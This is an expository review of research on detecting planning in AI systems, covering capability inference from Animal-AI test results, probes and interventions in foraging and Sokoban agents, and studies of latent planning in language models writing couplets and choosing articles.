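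The method infers an agent's abilities by running this calculation backwards. Suppose an agent fails to get a hidden reward at the top of a ramp. It may be bad at ramps, or it may lack object permanence. If an agent passes 10% of tasks that involve its weakness and 90% of those that don't, the failure fits both explanations equally well. But suppose the agent then passes all three tasks in which it must climb a ramp to a visible reward. The probability of those results is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 if it is bad at ramps, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 if it lacks object permanence. If we considered the two explanations equally likely at first, the second is now 729 times as likely as the first.

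Burden and colleagues first used the method on 68 entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, with 69 simple tasks. Two entries, Thursday and MadStorks, passed 30% and 28% of the tasks. They estimated that Thursday was better at navigation but had a strong tendency to move to the right. Both estimates were very uncertain, and nobody could check them because the agents' true abilities were unknown.

To test the method, the researchers split into two teams. One invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and generated their results on more than 2,000 O-PIAAGETS tasks. Each agent was only a set of rules for how likely it was to pass each kind of task, so none of them ran in the arena. The other team received the results without the agents' descriptions and had to infer what each agent could do.

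The method described the agent correctly in about 75% of cases. It was best at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent. For example, one agent had object permanence but passed only 10% of tasks with lava (the death zones). The method estimated the agent's ability to cope with lava at 8% and detected its object permanence. The method also predicted this agent's results on new tasks much better than a forecast based on the overall pass rate.

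The method did worse when an agent's weakness depended on something not included in the layout. One agent kept track of hidden rewards only in cup tasks. The layout did not include task type, so the method inferred that the agent probably had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms, which appeared in every hidden-reward task except the cup tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 for all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout.

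### The two fraudsters

Two of the invented agents were "fraudsters", which lacked object permanence but always went to the place where they had last seen the reward. The first passed every task in which this strategy worked and failed the rest. The second passed 95% of the tasks in which the strategy worked and 25% of the others.

The method did not detect either fraudster. It gave both the same object permanence score as an agent that passed every task, about 50, which was near the top of the scale. The team working from the results concluded that both had object permanence. They described the first as a high performer with no particular weakness and thought the second had only a slight preference for moving left. Another agent, which had object permanence but a poor memory, scored only 28, below both fraudsters.

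The fraudsters' rule failed only in some chick tasks. Just 36 chick tasks in the whole set required object permanence, so the first fraudster still passed about 99% of all tasks. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. But this might not be enough, because the layout had no entry for whether the reward had moved since the agent last saw it. With more weight on the failures, the method might attribute them to lava, much as it attributed the failures of the agent that could do only cup tasks to platforms.

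One could also object to the label "fraudster". These agents go to a place where they can see no reward, which fits the behavioural definition of acting as if the reward still exists. They fail only when the reward moves while out of view. Calling them fraudsters assumes that object permanence includes working out where a hidden object has gone, not just knowing that it still exists.

A researcher could check whether an agent simply goes to where it last saw the reward by splitting the hidden-reward tasks into those where the reward was still there and those where it wasn't. An agent following this rule would pass every task in the first group and fail every task in the second. However, this comparison works only for a rule the researcher has thought of, and a trained agent may have learned a different one.

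## Game agents that return to unseen food or plan box routes

Researchers can study an artificial agent's behaviour, and they can also record its network's activity while it plays and look there for a remembered place or an intended route. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did this with agents that forage for food they can't see, but they didn't alter the activity to find out whether it guided the agents. Bush, Chung and colleagues ran that kind of test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, but their agent plays a puzzle game in which every goal is in view. Both teams used model-free training, which means they didn't give their agents a model of the world. This kind of training had already produced model-based choices in the two-step task.

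### Foraging through a small window

ForageWorld is a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena. It eats cows, which wander out from fixed patches. When it has eaten most of the cows in a patch, it has to go elsewhere and come back later. Lakes never run dry, and predators chase the agent when they see it. Each episode uses a new arena, so the agent can't learn during training where the food will be.

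The agent gets no reward for finding a patch. Its reward at each step depends on four bodily levels:

reward = 0.1 × [1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy)]

Each s is +1 if the level is above 5, half the maximum, and −1 if it is below 5. An agent with all four levels above 5 therefore gets 0.5 per step, and this drops to 0.3 if its food level falls below 5. If its food level is still 7, walking to a distant patch brings no extra reward on the way. The walk is worthwhile only because the agent can eat when it arrives and avoid a later loss, so it is an instrumental step toward an unseen goal.

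Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a 512-unit recurrent network for 3 billion steps with PPO, the model-free method that also produced the best Animal-AI entries. They froze the weights and tested the agents in new arenas. Early in an episode, the agents walked in widening loops around their starting point. Later they returned to patches they had found, often by direct routes, and ate about once every 95 steps.

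For comparison, the researchers trained an agent without recurrence, which could respond only to its current input. It performed much worse, often got stuck walking in small loops, and died sooner. (The paper shows the difference in learning curves but gives no single figure.) This is good evidence that the task requires memory, but it doesn't show what the agents remembered. An agent might need memory only to avoid searching the same ground twice.

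### Which patch the agent returned to

To find out what influenced the agents' choices, Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 revisit decisions by five agents. They looked at each choice 50 steps before the agent ate, and used a regression to predict whether an agent would return to a patch based on its history with that patch. A positive coefficient means a return was more likely.

| The agent's history with the patch | Coefficient |
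|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 |
| Error in predicting its own position there | 0.095 |
| Predators met there | −0.093 |
| Meals eaten there | −0.080 |
| Length of stay | −0.064 |
| Drinks taken nearby | 0.007 |

The agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. They tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. Drinking had no detectable effect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the negative coefficient in their table implies the opposite.

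These histories predict the choices only weakly. The reported fit implies that the regression typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The regression also has no term for distance. A patch that the agent left recently is usually close, so the coefficient for recent visits may partly reflect a tendency to go to nearby patches.

The effect of cows is better evidence that the agents remembered something about the food, but they could have remembered the cows without planning to eat them. Like Lind's learner with a memory added, the network may have learned a high stored value for walking toward places where it remembers cows.

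It would help to know whether the agents head for remembered cows when hungry and for remembered water when thirsty, as an agent that acts to bring about an outcome should. In a separate analysis, an agent's food level was among the main predictors of when it switched between short, medium and long movements. Hunger therefore seems to affect how far the agents travel, but the analysis doesn't show whether it affects which remembered place they choose.

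### What probes and interventions can prove

Both teams trained probes to read variables from their networks' activity. A *linear probe* multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results. For example, suppose two units have activities of 2 and 1, and we want to predict whether the agent will go left or right. If the weights for "left" are 1 and −1, the score for left is 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. If the weights for "right" are −1 and 1, the score for right is −1. The score for left is higher, so the probe predicts that the agent will go left. Researchers train the probe's weights on recorded moments when they know what the agent did next, then test the probe on new moments.

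An accurate probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. If the agent doesn't use it, changing that information won't change what the agent does. A probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activity, so researchers keep their probes simple and compare them with probes given only the agent's raw input.

In this example, researchers could intervene by adding the weights for "right" to the two activities, changing the activities to 1 and 2. The probe would then predict right. If the agent also goes right, the activities they changed probably help control its choice. They should also try random changes of the same size, because almost any disturbance might change what an agent does.

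A successful intervention is evidence that the activity affects behaviour, but it doesn't show how the activity arose. Activity that triggers a habit could pass the same test as activity that represents a plan. A failed intervention is harder to interpret because the network may store the same information in more than one place.

### Decoding where a forager will be

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an agent's position a given number of steps earlier or later. They trained the probes on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The probes did better than a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents can remember and plan over long periods.

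But a probe can predict an agent's future position even if the agent has no plan. We can predict where a rolling ball will be in a second from its current position and speed. The foraging agents' movements were also predictable, because they kept returning to their starting point in the middle of the arena.

Suppose an agent is typically 20 squares east or west of the start, and 50 steps later it has, on average, come halfway back. If its movement varies randomly enough to keep it typically 20 squares away, its typical displacement over those 50 steps is also 20 squares, so a baseline that predicts no movement is typically wrong by 20 squares. A probe that uses only the agent's present position, and always predicts a halfway return, is typically wrong by about 17. The probe therefore beats the baseline without any information about the agent's intentions.

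The researchers trained the network to report its position relative to the start, as well as to forage. When they removed the position objective, the probes' predictions of both past and future positions fell to chance. The paper describes the agents' memory and planning as "emergent", but the information that the probes decoded depended on explicitly training the network to track its position.

Agents trained without the second objective moved in much the same way and did about as well in small arenas, but they did worse in large ones. They could evidently explore and return to food without encoding future positions in a form that a linear probe could read, though they may have stored similar information in another form.

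To look for a plan, a researcher could compare moments when an agent is in the same place, facing the same way and seeing the same things, but later goes to different patches. A probe that predicted the right patch would be detecting more than the agent's current movement. The researcher would then need to intervene to find out whether the agent used that information.

### Reading box routes in Sokoban

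In Sokoban, an agent has to push boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there for good. Bush and colleagues used boards of 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets. The agent sees the whole board, so the game tests planning but not the pursuit of unseen goals. The agent must find the route itself, and its first push may decide whether it can still solve the puzzle many moves later.

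The agent was a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning*. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a *tick*. Each layer has a position for every square of the board, and each position holds 32 numbers that the network carries from one tick to the next.

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They checked whether the agent met their three conditions for planning: it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They don't require an agent to have an explicit model of the world, because it could predict consequences in some other way.

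The researchers first used probes to look for plans. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The researchers drew the predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the agent often had a complete solution early in the game.

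They then watched these routes change from tick to tick. In one level, the first route led a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. This route would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it or reaching another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows disappeared from the corridor and a longer route that worked replaced them. In other levels, the agent at first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the route for one of them.

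Bush and colleagues also added a wall across the agent's intended route after the game had started. In the five examples they show, the agent found another way. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three examples and kept to its old route in two. They suggest the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. These illustrations come from levels the researchers designed, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

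### Time to think

If the agent works out a route over several ticks, it should benefit from extra time before it moves. Bush and colleagues tested this by making the agent stand still for up to five steps, called *thinking steps*, each of which gave the network three more ticks. The probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became more accurate with each tick.

The researchers also built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor, and a second target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the second box onto the entrance target looks like progress, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve. The table gives the number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels.

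| Length of the corridor | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

In the longest corridors, the probes showed a route growing backward from the far end. When the route reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan and decided to push the nearby box out of the way. This is consistent with the agent searching for a route, but the timing alone is weaker evidence, because any signal that spreads from square to square takes longer to cross a long corridor, whether or not the agent compares routes.

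Bush and colleagues also tested the agent at many points during training. It began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could decode its routes well. This correlation supports their explanation, but the benefit and the probes' accuracy could both have increased because the agent was getting better at the game.

### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. To steer it onto the long route, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then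 solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Long path for the agent | Random control | Long route for the box | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because the random changes sent the agent along the long path in about 30% of cases. Their success varied greatly from one change to another. The changes based on trained probes worked much more often, especially for the agent's own path.

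The researchers repeated the changes on the short route at every step, which kept discouraging the agent from returning to it. But they marked only the start of the long route. In the examples they show, the network filled in the rest itself, and the probes could detect it after four moves. This would be hard to explain if the activity controlled only the next move.

### The same kind of agent on harder levels

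Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and tested it on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box movements reached an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, which is high only if the probe finds most of the real pushes and makes few false predictions. The probe predicted more than 90% of box movements correctly even 50 steps ahead.

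Their interventions were less successful. When they changed the activity to make the agent push a box in another direction, it did so in 49.3% of cases. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have left the box stuck. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box. An agent that avoids trapping a box seems to take the consequences into account, but it may also have learned a simple rule against pushing boxes into walls.

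Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in ordinary play, and they managed to change the agent's own direction in only 7.1% of cases. Bush and colleagues had succeeded in more than 90%, but that figure measures something different because they offered their agent a second workable path and kept intervening until it had solved the level.

In these harder levels, six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent could solve only with this extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the time. The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five steps of a game. Each step of the circle lowered the score by 0.1 points and left the board unchanged, but it gave the network three more ticks.

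Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the agent was circling to gain time. When they forced it to stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The agent's intended routes were also less accurate than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during it. These results are good evidence that many circles served to give the network more time, though some may have been accidents.

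The researchers found no evidence that the agent kept several complete plans at once, gave each a value and picked the best. They said with low confidence that it doesn't search this way. The evaluation of plans, the second part of Bush's definition, is therefore less certain than the other two parts.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain much more of the process in a later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that they could read the routes without probes. Each layer has 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In many channels, which the researchers call *path channels*, a high number at a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

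Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, with clear floor in between. The network first marks "push right" at the box and at the square next to the target. Connections between the channels then extend the route forward from the box and backward from the target until the two parts meet. If a wall is in the way, the network puts a negative number there. The same connections carry this number back along the route, erasing the route so that another can replace it.

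When the network represents two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and cut the connections that cause this suppression, and both routes stayed active. The network can therefore represent alternatives and choose between them, at least over short stretches, which partly fills the gap left by the 2024 study.

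To test whether the agent depended on these channels, the researchers erased the information the channels had carried over and let the network recompute it from the current board alone. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing only 37 path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

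Interventions on the channels also worked better than interventions based on probes. For the agent's own movements, they succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe-based ones, counting any alternative direction as a success. The probes had given some weight to channels that only correlated with the route. Using the probes alone would have led researchers to underestimate how much these plans matter.

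Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network has learned part of a world model, since its connections encode where a push will take a box. They also compare the numbers in the path channels to action values, though these numbers don't include the penalty for each step. The network usually takes a short route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

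The agent therefore meets Bush's definition fairly well. It forms routes, rejects those it predicts will fail, and acts on the rest. It is less clear that its actions are goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. All targets in Sokoban are worth the same, and none of these experiments tested whether the agent would stop pushing boxes to a target that had been made worthless.

The 2025 study found the same mechanisms in four other networks with the same design. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied similar probes to other recurrent Sokoban players. In that paper, a two-layer model started with a less complete plan than a deeper model, but caught up over the next few moves and solved almost as many levels. Arghal and colleagues have also tried to decode plans from a language-model agent.

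### Changing a remembered goal

The Sokoban experiments altered intended routes to visible goals, while the ForageWorld study only recorded activity related to places out of view. Researchers could combine the two approaches by changing a foraging agent's memory of where the food is and observing where the agent goes.

A researcher could build a version of ForageWorld with one patch far to the west of the starting point and another equally far to the east. In half of the episodes, the west patch has many cows and the east patch has few, and in the other half the reverse is true. The agent visits both patches in random order and returns to the start, where it can see neither. The researcher then sets its hunger and thirst to the same levels in every episode. If a probe can decode which patch had more cows at this point, the information must come from the agent's memory.

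The researcher then takes an episode in which the west was rich and changes the activity once, so that the probe reads "east". An agent that uses this memory should then walk east. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. The researcher also has to check the agent's estimate of its own position, which the second training objective provides. If that estimate changes too, the agent may be going the wrong way because it is wrong about its own position, not about where the food is.

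Walking east could still be a stored response to the altered memory. To test for planning, the researcher could set up the world so that the agent must do something else first to reach the eastern patch. ForageWorld agents can make a pickaxe and use it to remove stone. Suppose the agent has seen, on its way back to the start, that stone now blocks the way east but not the way west. If the altered memory leads it to make a pickaxe before it sets out, it is probably combining the memory with what it knows about the route. This would be convincing only if the agent had never met the same combination of memory and blocked route in training.

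The change would be harder to make than in Sokoban, where each square has its own place in the network. In the foraging network, the same units can carry information about both past and future positions, so changing the remembered food might disturb other memories. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found less of this overlap at long time spans in networks from which they had removed 90% of the connections, so those networks would be a good place to start. If the agent still walked west, that wouldn't show it had no plan, because the probe might have picked out the wrong activity, as happened with the agent's movements in Sokoban.

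A brief literature search did not find this experiment, although someone may have run it. In the closest paper it found, *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), researchers inserted a precomputed pattern of activity into a recurrent navigation agent to see whether the agent would find its way faster, and scrambled parts of the pattern to see which mattered. This tests whether the activity helps the agent navigate, but it doesn't replace one remembered goal with another.

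## Words a language model has chosen but not yet written

Researchers have already replaced one unseen goal with another in language models and observed the effect. The goals were words the model had not yet written, like "box" in the couplet about the flat. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its input at each step is the prompt plus what it has written so far.

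While the model writes the second line of a couplet, the first line stays in the input, so the model can always look back at the sound that the last word has to match. It could improvise, writing any sensible second line and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write toward it. Choosing the word first would be *latent planning*, which is planning that a language model does internally without writing it out.

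### Writing toward a rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for words that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had chosen but not yet written. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers had trained a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of *features*, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. At the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the sound of "grab it" had helped activate them.

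The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". The researchers also suppressed both rhyming words and added a "green" feature from another poem, which affected the last word only if they did it at the line break.

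To see how often such a change works, they added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But in a poem about a bot, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words hardly lead up to "green". The 70% figure measures how often the model reached the word, not how well the rest of the line led up to it.

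Adding a word that the model would not have chosen shows that activity at the line break can control the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature is better evidence of what the model normally does, because the model activated that feature on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They also say their examples are selected successes, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments because Anthropic has not released the model.

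### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the couplet result into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- The representation causes the model to write that word later (*forward planning*).
- The representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make room for it (*backward planning*).

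The "rabbit" features met both conditions, since they led to "rabbit" and to the comparison before it. The second condition excludes many cases in which a model only represents an answer before writing it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the answer has not affected the words before it.

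A probe that predicts a later word doesn't establish even the first condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written 6, a probe can find the 6 in its activity, add 6, and correctly predict that the model will write 12 three numbers later. But the model only has to add 2 each time, and it may have no representation of 12 until it gets there.

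Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the models' activity at the end of the prompt. For one model, Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer. The researchers then replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time and usually still wrote the original one. The wording before the animal's name didn't point to a particular animal either. For example, one model introduced "a small, curious fox", but the same description would fit many other animals.

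### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

In a simpler test, Hanna and Ameisen gave models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be continued with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant", but the right choice depends on that word. Choosing "an" is therefore a very small instrumental step toward writing "accountant".

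Training a model to predict the next word gives it a reason to consider the word after that. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe this with an equation that sums over everything the model might go on to write. In our example, it becomes:

chance of "an" = sum over nouns of (chance of the noun × chance of "an" before that noun)

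Suppose the next noun is "accountant" with probability 0.7 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3. The probability of "an" is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. But a model could produce this probability without doing the sum. It might have learned from its training text that "an" often follows phrases about financial records, much as the model-free agent in the flat stored a value for taking the key. If so, removing its representation of "accountant" should not change the probability it gives to "an".

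The researchers used 458 descriptions, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two groups separately. They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 billion to 14 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a network. All five were right on more than 80% of the "a" descriptions, but the two smallest always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better on the "an" descriptions, and the largest got more than 80% of them right.

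Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features representing the coming noun and intervened on them. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero made that choice less likely. When it had chosen the wrong article where "an" was correct, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. This worked even in the two middle-sized models, which had far fewer such features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Boosting random features did not help. A stored link between financial records and "an" would not explain these results.

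Neither change had much effect on the "a" descriptions. The models seem to write "a" by default and to rely on the upcoming noun only when it requires "an", so a correct "a" is poor evidence of planning.

### Is "an accountant" one phrase?

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature favours "an" simply because the two words often occur together. When they boosted the feature while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of the influence passed through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". When they boosted the noun features in unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

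A more serious objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single phrase that takes several tokens to write. Choosing "an" would then be the first step in writing that phrase, and the model would not be choosing one word for the sake of another.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task. In one example, there were 5 dogs and 4 left, and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". It has to work out the number before choosing between "is" and "are", and it seems unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a single phrase. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was correct. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the two smallest mostly wrote "are". Zeroing the features for the coming number made "is" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely.

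The smaller models could subtract, but they did not use the answer to choose the verb that came before it. Every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb, and the smaller models still gave it when the verb was wrong, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

The reply makes the single-phrase explanation less plausible, but it doesn't show that the models can plan in unfamiliar situations. English text contains many examples of verbs agreeing with numbers, so a model could have learned a fixed rule that produces "is" from "one". Such a rule would meet both conditions, because neither requires the model to compare plans. Bush and colleagues' definition, which they used for the Sokoban agent, also requires a model to evaluate the consequences of its plans.

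When several animals were left but the researchers supplied "is", the largest models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, tended to write "1", which fit the verb but was wrong. An agent committed to giving the right number would have written it despite the bad grammar.

The results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", performance was worse and the interventions had little effect. Chinese uses different counting words for different kinds of noun. When the researchers replaced the features for one upcoming noun with those for another, the models switched to the matching counting word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. The Chinese test used only ten sentences.

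### How much of the line does the rhyme control?

A couplet requires the model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the five Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the largest model found a rhyme about 60% of the time. Its internal activity suggested that it mostly improvised, with little sign of a plan when it began the second line. As that line neared its end, features that detect a line ending led the model to retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line.

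The researchers suppressed the features for that sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and some of the words before it also changed. To test whether the models had changed these words to set up the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and had the models choose it again, while still steering them toward the new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme about as often after the changed words as after the original ones. They therefore met the first condition but showed little sign of meeting the second.

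Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and argue that all of them plan. They had each model write a couplet, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing last word. For example, it had to complete "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, although they could no longer see the line it rhymed with. When the researchers steered the models toward a different rhyme, the new lines led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

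The two tests may give different results because they measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which could hide the benefit of a well-prepared line. Maar and colleagues did not steer the model during that step. But a model could pass their test by preparing only the last few words, for instance by writing "in the" before "night". Hanna and Ameisen found features for such short phrases in a minority of couplets. When they boosted these features in stories, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a coherent sentence that adapted to the added word only about 10% of the time.

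Where researchers intervene also matters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared prompts that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied activity from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results across five such pairs when they replaced the activity in every layer at one position.

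| Model | Activity replaced at the last word of the first line | Activity replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in all three model families, and did so better in larger models. But only Google's Gemma-3-27B relied on that activity. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five *attention heads*, parts of the network that copy information from one position to another. These heads carry the rhyme from the line's last word to the line break about halfway through the layers.

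The first column of the table is weak evidence of planning. Replacing the activity at "fright" in every layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so a model that improvised would also switch to rhyming with "fear". Maar and colleagues' steering has a similar weakness. It worked at the last word of the first line in all 23 models, usually in the early layers, but had a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. Ma and Rui's result for the line break in Gemma-3 27B is more informative, but they measured only the rhyme, so it bears on the first condition and not the second.

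### A model that improvises

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for a feature that pointed to a later word and that, when suppressed, changed the next word and at least one word between the two, and removed the later word. They found none. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. Until then, the output seemed to depend on sounds in the first line and the idea of having to grab something.

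The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to arrange a list of digits to form the largest possible number. A feature for "sort" was already active when the model began the first line of the program with "digits", the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with "max_num" instead, never sorted the digits, and failed the task's tests.

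Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the model had solved. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, but could not classify the other 36. Some were unclear because the later word was already in the prompt, so the model might have been copying it, and others because suppressing a feature made the model produce nonsense. The researchers found no rule for when the model planned.

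An earlier version of the model, without the final training to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It sometimes planned for the wrong word. In a task that called for a formula, it prepared for both a correct and an incorrect continuation. When the researchers suppressed the incorrect one, it wrote the right formula. Poor performance can therefore come from a bad plan as well as from having no plan.

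Gemma-2-2B may sometimes plan when it writes poetry, since the couplet result comes from one poem and the researchers could find only plans that their features captured. The result does show that two models can produce equally acceptable rhymes when only one shows signs of having planned.

### Plans that change along the way

A model may not keep to a plan that researchers find at the start of a text. Yan and colleagues asked two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write a series of 60 guesses at the heights of randomly chosen adults, and tried to predict later guesses from the models' activity. Predictions far ahead were poor, but predictions eight tokens ahead, or about three guesses, became much better as the series went on. Late in the series, the activity accounted for up to about 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and nearly all of it in Qwen's.

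Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so the model begins with a plan that it later drops. As its own writing fills the input, the plan becomes more stable. In a second experiment, the models continued a list of random numbers. When the list came from a distribution with an average of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When Llama had written the list, its first number averaged 9.4. The difference was not significant for Qwen, or for Llama when the distribution's average was −10.

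The height experiment relied on prediction alone, so the counting example applies here. The researchers asked for independent guesses, but the models always wrote their most likely next token. If their guesses settled into a repeating pattern, later numbers would become easy to predict even if the models had not planned them. A researcher could check this by replacing the activity partway through the series and seeing whether the later guesses changed.

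### From the next few words to the next room

These experiments show that a system trained to predict the next word can sometimes use a word it has not yet written to choose the one before it. But the evidence covers only short distances. "Accountant" comes one word after "an", and "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line. An agent that takes a key to another room may write hundreds of words along the way and receive new input after every action.

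Planning is also unusually easy in writing. If a model chooses "rabbit", nothing can stop it from writing the word, and the effect on its input is completely predictable. The agent in the flat has to know that the key fits the box, and the lock may still jam. It therefore has to learn what its actions do and change its plan when something goes wrong. None of the couplet studies tested these abilities.

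They also didn't vary the reward for using a particular word. A researcher could tell Haiku before it writes the couplet that a line ending in an animal earns no points. If Haiku chooses "rabbit" because it makes a good line, its "rabbit" features should weaken at the line break and the comparison should disappear from the line. If the features stay active and Haiku only replaces the last word when it gets there, the choice is closer to a habit.

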